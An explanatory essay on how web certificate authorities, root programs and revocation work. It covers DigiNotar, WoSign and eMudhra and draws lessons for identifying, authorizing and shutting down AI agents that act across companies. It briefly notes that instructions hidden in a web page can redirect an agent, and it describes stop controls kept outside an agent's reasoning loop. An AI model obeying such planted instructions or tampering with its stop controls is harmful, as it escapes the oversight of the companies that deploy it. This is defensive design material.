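# Who controls identity and revocation for AI agents that act across companies: lessons from web certificates

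## How certificates establish identity, and what changes when the visitor is an AI agent

A digital certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a given name, such as a website's domain. Browsers use certificates to tell a bank's website from a copy of it. They accept a certificate only if it traces back to a certificate authority (CA) on a short list. CAs check who controls a name and then sign a certificate for it. The companies that make browsers and operating systems keep these lists and can remove a CA from them.

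AI agents raise the same problem again. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, and companies now send agents to work on other companies' systems, for instance to place an order with a supplier. The supplier has to decide whether to let the agent in, and needs a way to keep it out later if things go wrong. There is no settled way to do either. The web's certificate system dates from the mid-1990s and has failed publicly many times, so there is a long record to learn from.

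### One connection, step by step

Suppose someone opens bank.example in Chrome. The bank's server holds a private key, which it uses to sign data, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check those signatures. Chrome has no prior record of which public key belongs to the bank.

The server first sends its certificate, which contains the name bank.example and a public key. Certificates are public, so an impostor could send a copy. The server also signs part of the exchange with its private key, and Chrome checks that signature against the public key in the certificate. This shows that the server holds the matching private key, but not that the key belongs to the bank.

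For that, Chrome checks the CA's signature on the certificate. The CA made this signature with the key of an intermediate certificate, which it uses for everyday issuance. The server sends the intermediate certificate along with its own. The CA signed the intermediate certificate with the key of its root certificate. The chain ends there because a root certificate carries only its own signature. Chrome looks for the root in its root store, the list of roots it trusts by default. If the root is on the list and a few other checks succeed, the page loads. Otherwise the user sees a warning.

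Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the open-source project behind Chrome, lists those other checks, which cover the certificate's dates, the strength of its keys, whether the chain runs through a CA that Chrome has blocked, and whether the certificate carries proof of public logging. The root store separately determines which CAs Chrome trusts, and Google adds and removes roots "at its sole discretion". Other software uses other lists. For example, Chrome on the iPhone can't use Google's root store because of Apple's policies.

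Any CA in the store can issue a valid certificate for any domain. Zeltser traces this old weakness in the design through more than a decade of failures in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, issued a certificate covering Google's domains and used it to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran. At the time, nobody outside a CA could see which certificates it was issuing.

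Certificate Transparency, which Google proposed in 2012 and enforced in Chrome by 2018, made that record public. A CA submits each new certificate to public logs that accept additions but no changes or deletions. The log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to publish the certificate within a set period, typically 24 hours. Chrome and Safari reject certificates that lack this proof. As Hardman points out in *Where Trust Bottoms Out*, the logs detect a bad certificate after the fact and do not prevent its use. They also detect it only if someone reads them. In September 2025 it emerged that Fina, a Croatian CA, had issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address the network company Cloudflare uses for a public service. Cloudflare's own alerts had missed them, and an outside researcher found them. Hardman's second objection is that the logs move trust around without removing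 it, since browser makers also decide which logs count.

### Four ways to withdraw trust

The mildest measure is for the CA to revoke a single certificate, usually because its private key has leaked or because the CA made a mistake in issuing it. Only one website is disrupted, until its operator installs a replacement. But it is hard to let browsers know that a certificate has been revoked. A CA can publish a list of revoked certificates, but some lists have grown to nearly 100 megabytes. It can also run a server that answers queries about individual certificates, but the server may respond too late, and each query reveals which site the user is visiting. Browsers have by default connected anyway when a check failed, so an attacker who controls the local network can block the query and keep using a stolen key.

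Chrome has largely stopped using live queries. According to Chromium's *CRLSets*, Google collects the CAs' revocation lists, fetching each at most once every few hours, and sends browsers a condensed selection called a CRLSet. It includes revoked CA certificates, and website certificates whose CA cited a compromised key or a withdrawn privilege. A website certificate revoked for another reason can keep working in Chrome until it expires.

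This is why the industry has turned to expiry as a substitute for revocation. The CA/Browser Forum, a consortium of CAs and browser makers that writes common rules, cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 60 months in 2012 to 200 days in 2026. It has scheduled cuts to 100 days in 2027 and 47 days in 2029. Chromium argues that very short lifetimes would ease or solve every problem with revocation. Hardman objects that each cut multiplies the work of renewal and still leaves a thief some time with a working key. Hardman adds that a renewal shows only that the CA will vouch for the owner again, since the owner may have kept the same key. Both points hold. Expiry limits the damage without anyone having to deliver a revocation message, but even 47 days is a long time for a thief to have a working key.

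A browser maker can also block the key of an intermediate certificate without waiting for the CA. In October 2026 a researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian CA, had generated eight intermediate keys with so little randomness that anyone could work them out and forge a certificate for any website. *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes how Google put fingerprints of the eight keys into a CRLSet, which covered every certificate that shared one of those keys. Chrome applied the block without a new version or a restart. A block like this cuts off every honest website whose certificate depends on the key, and it applies only within the browser. Apple did not fix the command-line tools built into macOS until 9 November, according to anoni.net's *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026).

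Removing a root has an even broader effect. The decision belongs to the root program, which is the team and policy behind a root store. Chrome's root program removed one of eMudhra's two roots within weeks of the report. According to Chromium, a new list typically takes 24 hours to reach browsers after its release, but machines on which a company has switched off component updates must wait for the next full browser update. Once the list arrives, every website under the root fails unless its operator has already moved to another CA. *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported eMudhra's first estimate that about 30,000 certificates would have to migrate.

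For eMudhra's other root, Chrome chose a cut-off date. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates whose earliest log timestamp fell after 16 November 2026. Chrome uses the timestamp from the transparency logs because a CA writes the issue date on a certificate itself and could backdate it. Certificates logged by the cut-off keep working, so website operators can wait until their next renewal to switch to another CA. The drawback is that any bad certificate already in the logs also stays valid, a risk Chrome had not accepted for the eight keys it knew to be weak. A company can override the cut-off on its own machines by marking the root as trusted there.

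### Signatures and accountability

Ryan Hurst, a security practitioner who once consulted for DigiNotar, distinguishes two structures that the word "chain" conflates. In *From Chains to Trees*, on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Hurst calls one of them "a cryptographic graph of signed bindings", which consists of keys, names, and the keys that authorized them. The other is "a governance hierarchy of accountability", which explains why a relying party accepts a CA's authority and when it stops. A relying party is whoever accepts a credential and acts on it, here the browser. Hurst says nearly every interesting failure in the web's history occurred in the gap between the two structures.

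The Chrome Root Program, for example, set a cut-off for eMudhra's second root because it judged that eMudhra's answers about how it handled its keys did not show that the risk ended with the eight weak ones. A certificate issued under that root on 17 November, after the cut-off, carries signatures as mathematically sound as those on one issued the day before. Checking signatures could not have produced the program's judgment, which required someone with the standing to question eMudhra and act on poor answers.

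*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 standards, papers and industry sources and found that methods of proving an AI agent's identity are the most mature part of the field. Existing standards cover passing permissions from one party to another only in simple cases, and work on governance is mostly limited to diagnosing problems.

### The parties to an agent's action

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes an agent as a language model inside two layers of ordinary software. The harness runs a loop in which the model outputs a proposed step and the harness carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. The scaffold connects the model to tools and services.

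Suppose a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent orders steel through a supplier's server. The manufacturer is the deployer, meaning that it runs the agent and the agent acts on its behalf. The model developer trained the model and usually serves it from its own computers. The credential issuer produced the agent's proof of identity, and could be the manufacturer's own login system, a cloud provider or the supplier. The supplier is the relying party.

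*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) reduces most identity systems to three roles: an issuer, a holder and a verifier. On the web, these are the CA, the website and the browser. The agent case differs in two ways. First, a website proves its name to a visitor who usually shows no certificate, but a visiting agent must prove its own identity to the supplier, which has no browser maker to curate a list of issuers for it. Second, the holder is now several parties. The manufacturer answers for the agent, the model developer has shaped much of its behavior, and a cloud company may own the machine it runs on.

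It is also less clear what the name on the credential should refer to. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the agent configured with its instructions and tools, the workload (one running copy), and the authority a person or organization has delegated to it. The choice determines what is blocked when trust is withdrawn. Refusing a model would shut out every deployer that uses it, while refusing one workload might leave thousands of identical copies running.

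*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) sets four requirements for an agent that works at another organization. That organization must be able to verify the agent's identifier without prior contact. Trust must work across companies without a common authority. The model and instructions the agent is running must be checkable, and every action must be traceable to the agent's identity and model. Web certificates meet the first requirement but not the second, because they depend on the root programs, and they were never meant to cover the software behind a name.

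### How agents identify themselves today

Many agents use an API key, a long secret string that a service issues to a customer's software. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat an agent as an identity in its own right. The service can cancel a key in moments. But if five agents share the key, the service cannot cut off one without cutting off the other four, and it cannot tell from its logs which one misbehaved.

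Delegated access tokens are more precise. Under OAuth 2.0, the standard behind "log in with Google" buttons, a person or company authorizes software to do certain things for a limited time, and the software presents a token as evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a growing preference for "on-behalf-of" tokens, which identify both the agent and the party it acts for, so that the agent no longer passes as its user. OAuth works well for a single delegation, but it has no standard way to trace authority when one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third.

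Inside company networks and clouds, a running program can get a workload certificate. An issuing service inspects the program and its host, then issues a short-lived credential. Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most mature option, but note that it authenticates the container but not its contents. Some agents also sign their web traffic. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs every request so the receiving website can check where it came from.

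### Identity, permission and shutdown

A valid credential establishes who is calling, which is authentication. Whether the caller may do what it asks is a separate decision, called authorization. Hurst, in another post on Unmitigated Risk, gives the example of a certificate for payments.example.com, which shows that the caller controls that domain but does not make the caller an approved vendor. A company that confuses the two opens its systems to anyone who can obtain a certificate. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, adds that a service can also establish that an agent has authority to act without learning which person gave it. Flanagan worries that identifiers meant to build trust in agents will let companies track the people behind them.

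Even when both questions are answered correctly, an agent's behavior remains uncertain. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, and a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can redirect an agent while its credential stays valid. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do. Someone will therefore eventually want to stop an agent that is already running.

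If a supplier refuses a purchasing agent's credential, the agent can make no new requests there, but its process keeps running and may be dealing with a dozen other companies. Whoever controls the machine running the agent can shut the agent down. The model developer can also stop serving the model, which leaves the surrounding software with nothing to propose its next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes designs that place the stop control in system privileges outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with it, and others that allow milder steps first, such as slowing the agent's use of tools.

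Work that an agent has started may continue after its process stops. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs a case in which an agent has placed a message in another company's queue and made a reservation there. Its owner cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees the process exit. But the message is still in the queue, and a remote worker can pick it up and turn the reservation into a completed transaction. In MCP and A2A, two common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, cancellation is only a request, and the confirmation shows that the other side received or attempted it.

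Killing the remote worker as well would be crude, since it may be doing legitimate work for somebody else. Zhu and Wang instead propose that each service involved put up a barrier at the point where an action takes effect and refuse anything that depends on the withdrawn authority. The barrier does not undo actions that took effect before it went up. If a service cannot confirm that its barrier is in place, their protocol records the outcome as indeterminate, and it never counts a timeout as a successful stop.

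## How browsers, certificate authorities and auditors came to share the power to distrust

Browser makers could remove a certificate authority (CA) from their lists of trusted CAs, but no law gave them this power, and they barely used it for the web's first fifteen years or so. During that time, accountants, standards bodies and the CAs themselves gained a say in who belonged on the lists. The 2011 break-in at DigiNotar was the first serious test of this arrangement, and much of today's rulebook came after it.

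### The first roots and the first audits

Netscape, whose browser led the market in the mid-1990s, introduced encrypted web connections in 1995 and built a set of root certificates into its software. According to *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, the design assumed that certificate authorities (CAs) would not issue fraudulent certificates, browsers would honor revocations, and the list of roots would stay stable. Netscape controlled the list. CAs on it could sell certificates that worked without a warning, so they had good reason to accept a browser maker as gatekeeper.

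It was not hard to become a trusted certificate authority (CA). *Certificate Authority Collapse* (Arnbak and van Eijk, 2012) describes a largely unregulated industry in which a newcomer could pay to join an established CA's chain. It cites data suggesting that about 650 organizations in more than fifty jurisdictions held a root or intermediate certificate that Mozilla's or Microsoft's software accepted.

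Browser makers could not inspect that many organizations, so they came to rely on auditors, who work under one of two schemes. The American and Canadian accounting institutes created the first, WebTrust. Under it, a CA's managers state in writing that they keep certain controls, and an accounting firm tests the controls and gives an opinion on the statement. Under the second, the European standards body ETSI publishes requirements for CAs, and a certification firm checks a CA against them and issues a certificate of conformity.

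Either way, the CA pays for the audit. This made audits cheap for browser makers, but it also limits what an audit can establish. Hurst writes on Unmitigated Risk that the auditors are usually accountants, not security specialists. They test a small sample of transactions, drawn from evidence the CA supplies.

Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, put its conditions in writing. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* dates the organization's first root store policy to 2004. Mozilla handled CAs' requests in Bugzilla, its public bug tracker, so anyone could read a CA's audit statements and object, though Mozilla still made the decisions.

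By Mozilla's account, the CA/Browser Forum, the consortium of CAs and browser makers, adopted its first guidelines in October 2006. They covered only Extended Validation (EV) certificates, so ordinary certificates still had no common rules. For an ordinary certificate, a CA might only email an address associated with the domain and wait for a reply. For an EV certificate, it also had to check the organization behind the domain, for example by phone or letter. Browsers displayed EV certificates more prominently, so CAs could charge more for them. In return, the CAs accepted stricter conditions, including that an auditor watch them generate the root key.

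### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. It sold website certificates and legally binding electronic signatures. It also issued certificates under PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate system, which citizens and agencies used for tasks such as vehicle and property registration.

The security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the firm's final report, dates the first intrusion to 17 June 2011, when someone broke into DigiNotar's public web servers. The servers that issued certificates were in a separate part of the network with no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder reached them on 1 July by tunneling through other machines in the company. The intruder first tried to issue a certificate the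 next day and first succeeded on 10 July.

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without exposing the key. Staff had to activate each key with a smartcard. But some CA servers were producing signed revocation lists automatically, which meant keys were active in the device. An intruder who controlled such a server could make the device sign a forged certificate without stealing a key.

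Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates and warned that there could be more. The intruder had gained full administrative rights on all eight CA servers. DigiNotar stored its logs on the same machines, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so investigators could not rely on a clean log. The software may also have been able to produce forgeries with the same serial number and dates as a genuine certificate. Nobody could therefore draw up a complete list of certificates to revoke.

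DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, when a routine check that had been out of order until that day turned up certificates with no matching record in the company's files. Staff revoked the forgeries they could find, in several batches over the next eight days, and brought in a security firm. On 28 July they learned that someone in Iran had been checking the status of a forged certificate. They still believed they had contained the break-in, and they told neither the browser makers nor the Dutch government.

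They had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's subdomains. From 4 August somebody used it on a large scale to pose as Google to people in Iran. Browsers queried DigiNotar's server to check whether a certificate had been revoked, and Fox-IT used the logged addresses to estimate the number of victims. Queries about the forged Google certificate came from 298,140 addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the others that were sampled belonged to proxies and similar services, which people use to hide or change their location. The count is rough because several people can share an address and some older browsers sent no queries. Until DigiNotar revoked the certificate, its server answered each query by confirming that the certificate was good, which was the standard answer for any serial number the server did not know.

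Whoever ran the attack could probably read the victims' email and collect their passwords, and could then use the email accounts to reset passwords on other services. The attack became public on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from Chrome on a Google support forum. Chrome showed the warning because Google had built in an extra check for its own certificates. Browsers without such a check would have accepted the fraudulent certificate. DigiNotar had known about the break-in for almost six weeks when the user posted the warning.

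### Removal, and the Dutch government's request for time

Browser makers acted within days. Microsoft removed two DigiNotar roots from its trust list on 29 August, and Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its products the same week. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons for the decision. DigiNotar had not told Mozilla about the forged certificates, even though some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site; nobody knew how many existed; and Mozilla had several reports of their use in attacks.

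Mozilla contrasted this with Comodo, a much larger CA that had issued fraudulent certificates earlier the same year. Comodo detected the problem, contained it and reported it at once, and Mozilla kept Comodo's roots. Several commenters on the announcement thought Mozilla had been too lenient. Another replied that removing a CA that had admitted its mistakes would teach the others to hide theirs. That argument is sound, and it explains why root programs still put so much weight on how a CA reports a failure. But the same commenter also argued, for reasons unrelated to honesty, that Comodo was too big to remove without harm.

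DigiNotar also issued certificates for the Dutch government, using a separate intermediate that traced back to the Dutch state's own root. The government's computer emergency team judged that the break-in had not affected these certificates and asked Mozilla to exempt them, which it did. A few days later the government withdrew that assessment because Fox-IT had found that the intruder had also reached the server that issued government certificates. At a press conference on the night of 2 September, the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, announced that the Netherlands would stop trusting DigiNotar altogether. The state took over the company's operations, and Mozilla dropped the exemption.

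The government's own systems still depended on DigiNotar. According to CIO, DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in various sectors in the Netherlands. Those on public websites were fairly simple to replace, and the government expected to finish within days. Certificates for automated connections between computers were much harder to replace, because nobody was there to click past a warning and both ends had to change together. For example, the vehicle registration agency exchanged data with the police, insurers and many other organizations, and all of them had to switch at the same moment or the links would fail.

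The government therefore asked Microsoft for more time. Forstrom (2011), in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*, announced that Microsoft would block every DigiNotar certificate worldwide but hold the update back in the Netherlands for one week, "at the explicit request of the Dutch government". Dutch users who wanted the update sooner could install it manually. Mozilla released its block on 6 September with no delay for the Netherlands, and worked with Dutch volunteers to contact the operators of affected websites.

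Microsoft's delay was reasonable in that Fox-IT had found no evidence that anyone had misused the government's certificates, and an immediate block would certainly have broken working systems. But it also left ordinary Dutch Windows users, who had not been consulted, less protected than everyone else. Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, counts the lack of an effective plan for such an event among the weaknesses that turned a problem into a disaster. The government would have had less need to ask for time if it had had a second CA's certificates ready to install.

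Removing the roots was also not enough, because other CAs had signed some of DigiNotar's certificates. This practice, called cross-signing, meant a browser could still reach a trusted root by another path. Mozilla therefore had to mark DigiNotar's certificates as explicitly distrusted, according to its 2011 security advisory. About a week after its first update, Microsoft added six more DigiNotar certificates to its block list, all cross-signed by the CAs Entrust and GTE (*More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins*, 2011).

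A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. The company's remaining government certificates lasted another eight days, and one system that the tax administration used stayed in service after DigiNotar's other public certificates were gone.

In a comment on Mozilla's announcement, Ken Dawber objected that Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner, and that innocent DigiNotar customers were suffering for it. Dawber wanted an outside body to decide, rather than a browser maker, and a competent CA to take over DigiNotar's work in the meantime. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that a new operator could do nothing about the forged certificates already in circulation. Veditz added that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser.

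Veditz was right that a new operator would not have solved the problem. The point about choosing another browser is weaker, because website owners cannot choose their visitors' browsers. Mozilla's decisions also reach well beyond Firefox. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *2025-10-15 Minutes of the Forum* (2025), a representative of the CA Sectigo noted that nearly all versions of Linux include Mozilla's root store, as does much device software that is hard to update.

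### The audits DigiNotar had passed

DigiNotar had passed its audits. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified on 1 November 2010 that the company's management of certificates met two ETSI standards, including the requirements for EV. The certification was valid for three years, subject to yearly checks, but the intruder got in less than eight months after it was issued.

DigiNotar had passed a WebTrust audit for EV certificates as well. De Bruijn (2008), who signed the report for PricewaterhouseCoopers, warned that errors or fraud might go undetected and that the report's conclusions might not hold in later periods. Such warnings are standard in auditing, but a browser must either accept or reject a CA and cannot pass an auditor's reservations on to the user.

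Fox-IT published its first findings on 5 September in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011). SC Magazine's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge* summarized them as passwords that were easy to brute-force, unpatched software, and servers without antivirus protection. The final report suggests how a company in this state could have satisfied an auditor. DigiNotar's division of its network into security zones followed best practice on paper, but the company did not strictly enforce the zones, and its firewall had many exceptions. An auditor who studied the design and tested a few samples might well have approved it.

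In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, posted to Mozilla's public mailing list, Schultze (2011) asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting audits from PricewaterhouseCoopers. Kathleen Wilson, who handled CA applications at Mozilla, replied that Mozilla had not yet decided. Others on the list disagreed about what had gone wrong. Jean-Marc Desperrier saw three possibilities: the audit criteria had gaps, DigiNotar had hidden things from the auditor, or the auditor had done poor work. Each required a different remedy, and Mozilla did not know which was true.

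A participant who signed as Ian G and had worked as an auditor doubted that Mozilla could ever find out whether an auditor had done its job properly, because the auditors were the experts and would have a plausible account of what they had done. Schultze thought that requiring CAs to publish more of the audit than a one-page statement would help. Lucas Adamski proposed suspending an auditor for six months if a CA it had passed was then compromised, for twelve months the second time, and for life after the third. That would give auditors a reason to look harder, but it would also punish a careful auditor for a break-in that no audit could have foreseen. Root programs later rejected the work of particular auditors in the WoSign and Symantec cases.

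### Common rules, a common database and Chrome's own list

The Forum's Baseline Requirements, which took effect in July 2012, cover every publicly trusted website certificate, not only EV certificates. The broad coverage matters because a browser will accept a forged certificate for a bank from any CA it trusts, however careless that CA is and however much the bank paid for its own certificate. The Requirements specify how a CA must check that a customer controls a domain, how it must protect its keys, and how soon it must revoke a faulty certificate. CAs have sometimes missed the revocation deadline.

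The Forum adopts a change only if it wins two thirds of the votes cast by CAs and more than half of those cast by browser makers, so neither side can pass a rule alone. CAs had reason to accept this because it gave them a single set of rules instead of several, and a vote on rules that browser makers might otherwise have written themselves. It also suited browser makers, since CAs would find it hard to call rules unfair after voting for them.

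The rules have force because root programs require CAs to follow them. From January 2013, Mozilla required audits against the Baseline Requirements. In June 2017, it began requiring that audits follow one another without gaps and that a CA's key be protected continuously from its creation.

Root programs also began to share their records. The Common CA Database, which started at Mozilla, holds each CA's root and intermediate certificates, policies and audit statements. A CA files these once for all the participating programs. The programs can then work from the same evidence, though each still decides separately whether to trust a CA.

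Google came late to running a root store for its browser. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) notes that Chrome had relied on the list in the user's operating system, so on Windows, for example, Microsoft chose which CAs Chrome trusted by default. Google could block a CA in Chrome but could not decide which ones were admitted. It published the first version of its own policy in December 2020 and launched its root program in September 2022. During the transition, it advised CAs to keep applying to operating system makers, according to its *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive*. A CA that wanted its certificates to work everywhere now had to satisfy Google's program too, and could hardly refuse because Chrome was the most widely used browser.

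### Who decides what today

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every CA in Chrome's root store to follow the latest Baseline Requirements. According to the policy, these requirements belong to the members of the Forum's working group, and no single organization, including Google, can grant exceptions to them. Google does, however, add stricter rules of its own.

The Forum did not vote on Chrome's limit on roots, for example, because the rule was about Chrome's own list. At the Warsaw meeting, Ryan Dickson of Chrome told the CAs that Google was considering capping the number of roots each could have at either two or four. About 15% of CA owners in Chrome's root store had more than the threshold Google had used in its estimates. Dickson invited comments on the draft. The policy published the following February set the limit at two from September 2027 and allowed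 temporary exceptions.

The Forum cannot expel a CA from a root store, because it has no root store of its own. Its members can tighten the rules for everyone, but if a CA breaks those rules, only the root programs can stop trusting it, each for its own software.

The programs often differ. In Warsaw, Microsoft's representative confirmed that the company was not accepting applications from new CAs, while Google was working through a short queue of them. Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA, a Greek CA, complained that one program was phasing out certificates that identify the visitor to a website while another might keep supporting them. *Certificate Root Stores* found that the major lists had been diverging and attributed this to a mix of ethics, politics and business.

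Auditors supply part of the evidence. Google requires a full audit at least once a year, from when a CA creates its root key until it destroys the key or the root leaves Chrome's list. A WebTrust audit must cover general CA practice, the Baseline Requirements and network security. Google accepts ETSI audits at its discretion. It can also order an extra audit, for example to verify that a CA has fixed a problem. Google can keep a CA off the list because of an auditor's report, but a good report does not entitle a CA to stay on it.

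CAs also report their own failures. A CA must post a report on any incident, however minor it thinks the incident is, to Mozilla's bug tracker, which several root programs now share. The Common CA Database sets the format and schedule. The report has to explain what went wrong in enough detail for outsiders to judge the CA's response, and other CAs, researchers and root programs can read it and ask questions. If the rules require the CA to revoke certificates by a certain date and it misses that date, it must file a second report about the delay.

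DigiNotar's silence about its break-in would now itself be a violation. A CA that has not yet disclosed an incident must notify Google and say when it will disclose it. A CA can still try to hide a break-in, but Certificate Transparency has made this harder.

Google also restricts cross-signing, which had allowed DigiNotar's certificates to get around the first blocks. A trusted CA must give Google at least three weeks' notice and get its approval before signing a CA certificate for an organization outside Chrome's root store. A CA must also tell Google at least 30 days before a sale, where the law allows, and Google may make the new owner apply again for a place in the root store.

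### Weighing a CA's value against its risk

The general test behind these rules is that a CA's root must provide "value to Chrome end users that exceeds the risk" of keeping it. Google's *Apply for Inclusion* adds that Google may remove a root that does not offer a broad service to browser users. A CA can therefore lose its place without breaking any particular rule.

Google measures a CA's value mainly by use. It looks at whether the CA is actively issuing website certificates, whether valid ones are visible across the internet, and whether Chrome relies on them when people browse. Google's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025) applied these criteria to roots that issue only test certificates. Such a root doesn't benefit users, but an attacker could still misuse its key.

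Risk is harder to measure, and the policy gives no formula for it. Google judges each incident in context, including how candid and prompt the CA was, and Mozilla makes a similar assessment. Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations* lists warning signs that might mean little alone, such as a CA using a post office box as its address. If several apply to a CA already in the root store, Mozilla should weigh the CA's risk against its value, and may then remove its roots or stop trusting certificates it issues after a set date.

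At the Warsaw meeting, Dean Coclin of DigiCert asked how a new CA with no customers could show value. Dickson replied that Google looks at the applicant's answers about its operations, its published policies, and whether it already does what Google hopes to see from every CA. Google thus judges new CAs largely on their plans and established ones on their traffic. This favors large CAs, because serving more websites gives a CA more value under the test and lets Google justify tolerating more risk. A cut-off date like the one for eMudhra partly corrects for this, because it lets Google drop a large CA without breaking its customers' websites overnight.

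The test also counts only Chrome's users. Zacharopoulos asked how Google could know that a root with no traffic in Chrome was unused elsewhere. Dickson answered that Google has no data from other browsers and makes its decisions for Chrome's users. By that standard, the links between the Dutch vehicle registry, the police and the insurers would have added nothing to DigiNotar's value, because they didn't involve a browser.

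## WoSign and Symantec: rejected audits and the slow removal of a large authority

Browser makers acted against two more certificate authorities (CAs) in 2016 and 2017. WoSign, a Chinese CA, had put false dates on certificates and concealed its purchase of another CA. Symantec, an American security company that owned several of the web's oldest CA brands, had let partner companies issue certificates with little supervision. So many websites used Symantec's certificates that some people doubted any browser could stop trusting it. Auditors had examined both companies regularly but missed much of what went wrong.

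### How investigators caught WoSign

A CA signs a certificate by running its contents through a hash function, which produces a short summary, and then signing the summary. If an attacker can make two certificates with the same summary, a signature on one is also valid for the other. By 2015 an older hash function, SHA-1, was no longer safe against this, and the CA/Browser Forum's rules banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking the start date in each certificate, but the CA writes that date itself.

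Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* describes 62 SHA-1 certificates from WoSign, all dated Sunday, 20 December 2015. Nearly all of WoSign's other certificates of this type had start times within Chinese working hours, with a visible dip at lunch, which suggests that staff approved them by hand. The 62 start times were scattered across all 24 hours of a day off. Mozilla thought WoSign had more likely created these certificates later and backdated them.

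Certificate Transparency supplied firmer evidence, because six of the 62 certificates contained timestamps from public logs dated 10 to 28 days after the certificates' start dates. A CA must obtain such a timestamp before signing the certificate that contains it, so WoSign could not have signed these six on 20 December. According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, three of the timestamps were from January 2016, after the ban, and the other three were from 31 December. There is therefore cryptographic proof of evasion for only three certificates, though the evidence for most of the others is strong. An outside researcher had also changed one value in a request to StartCom, an Israeli CA, and received WoSign certificates with the same December date.

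WoSign at first blamed a software bug for the six and said most of the rest were genuine. It later admitted to backdating 64 certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group.

The case of Tyro, an Australian payments company, suggests why a customer might want a backdated certificate. Some payment companies had old equipment that could not handle the newer replacement for the SHA-1 hash function. They could ask the browser makers for an exception, but the process was public and slow. Tyro's SHA-1 certificate from its usual CA expired on 7 June 2016. A day later, a new one from StartCom appeared in the public logs. It was dated 20 December 2015, a day when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade.

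### The hidden purchase of StartCom

Mozilla requires a CA to report any change of ownership. *WoSign’s Ownership of StartCom* (Markham, 2016) used public registers in three jurisdictions to show that WoSign owned a Hong Kong company, which owned a British company, which owned StartCom. The purchase went through on 1 November 2015. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, was StartCom's sole director, yet in February 2016 he told Mozilla that StartCom's legal ownership had not changed. When a former StartCom employee tried to publicize the sale, the company responded with legal threats.

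StartCom's certificates also suggested a link to WoSign. In December 2015 their serial numbers began to show an unusual pattern previously seen in WoSign's. The days when StartCom issued few certificates also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday. The two companies had voted separately on seven CA/Browser Forum ballots, although the Forum allows only one vote per corporate group. Their votes did not decide the outcome of any of these ballots.

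Wang suggested limiting WoSign to the Chinese market. Mozilla refused, saying that its users in China deserved CAs as trustworthy as anyone else's. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject certificates from either company dated after 21 October 2016. This limited the harm to existing customers, but it relied on certificate dates, which WoSign had been falsifying. To guard against this, Mozilla threatened to remove all WoSign and StartCom roots at once if it caught any more backdating. Google (2016) also concluded that WoSign had broken the rules knowingly and that managers at both CAs had tried to mislead browser makers about the purchase.

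### Mozilla rejects an auditor

Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, which had audited WoSign. *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* (Wilson, 2016) lists this among the sanctions. Gervase Markham, who led the investigation, explained in the same discussion that the ban was permanent and covered that office's work anywhere in the world, but not the firm's other offices.

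Some of the problems the auditors had missed were easy to see. In April 2015, Google noticed that all or most of WoSign's certificates had wrong or missing policy identifiers, and that some had an advertisement in a field meant for verified information about the customer. A screenshot in one of WoSign's incident reports later showed that a server used to check domains had software almost five years old.

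Other failures were harder for an outsider to find. For a time in 2015, a WoSign customer who had proved control of one domain could add any other domain to the order before submitting it. One customer got a certificate for github.com this way. WoSign said the bug was "too technical" for most auditors to find. Mozilla answered that a CA must tell its auditors about such problems rather than wait for the auditors to discover them. Mozilla was right, but this also means Ernst & Young deserves little blame for a bug WoSign did not disclose. The faults that anyone could have seen by reading the certificates are a better justification for the ban.

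### Symantec and its partners

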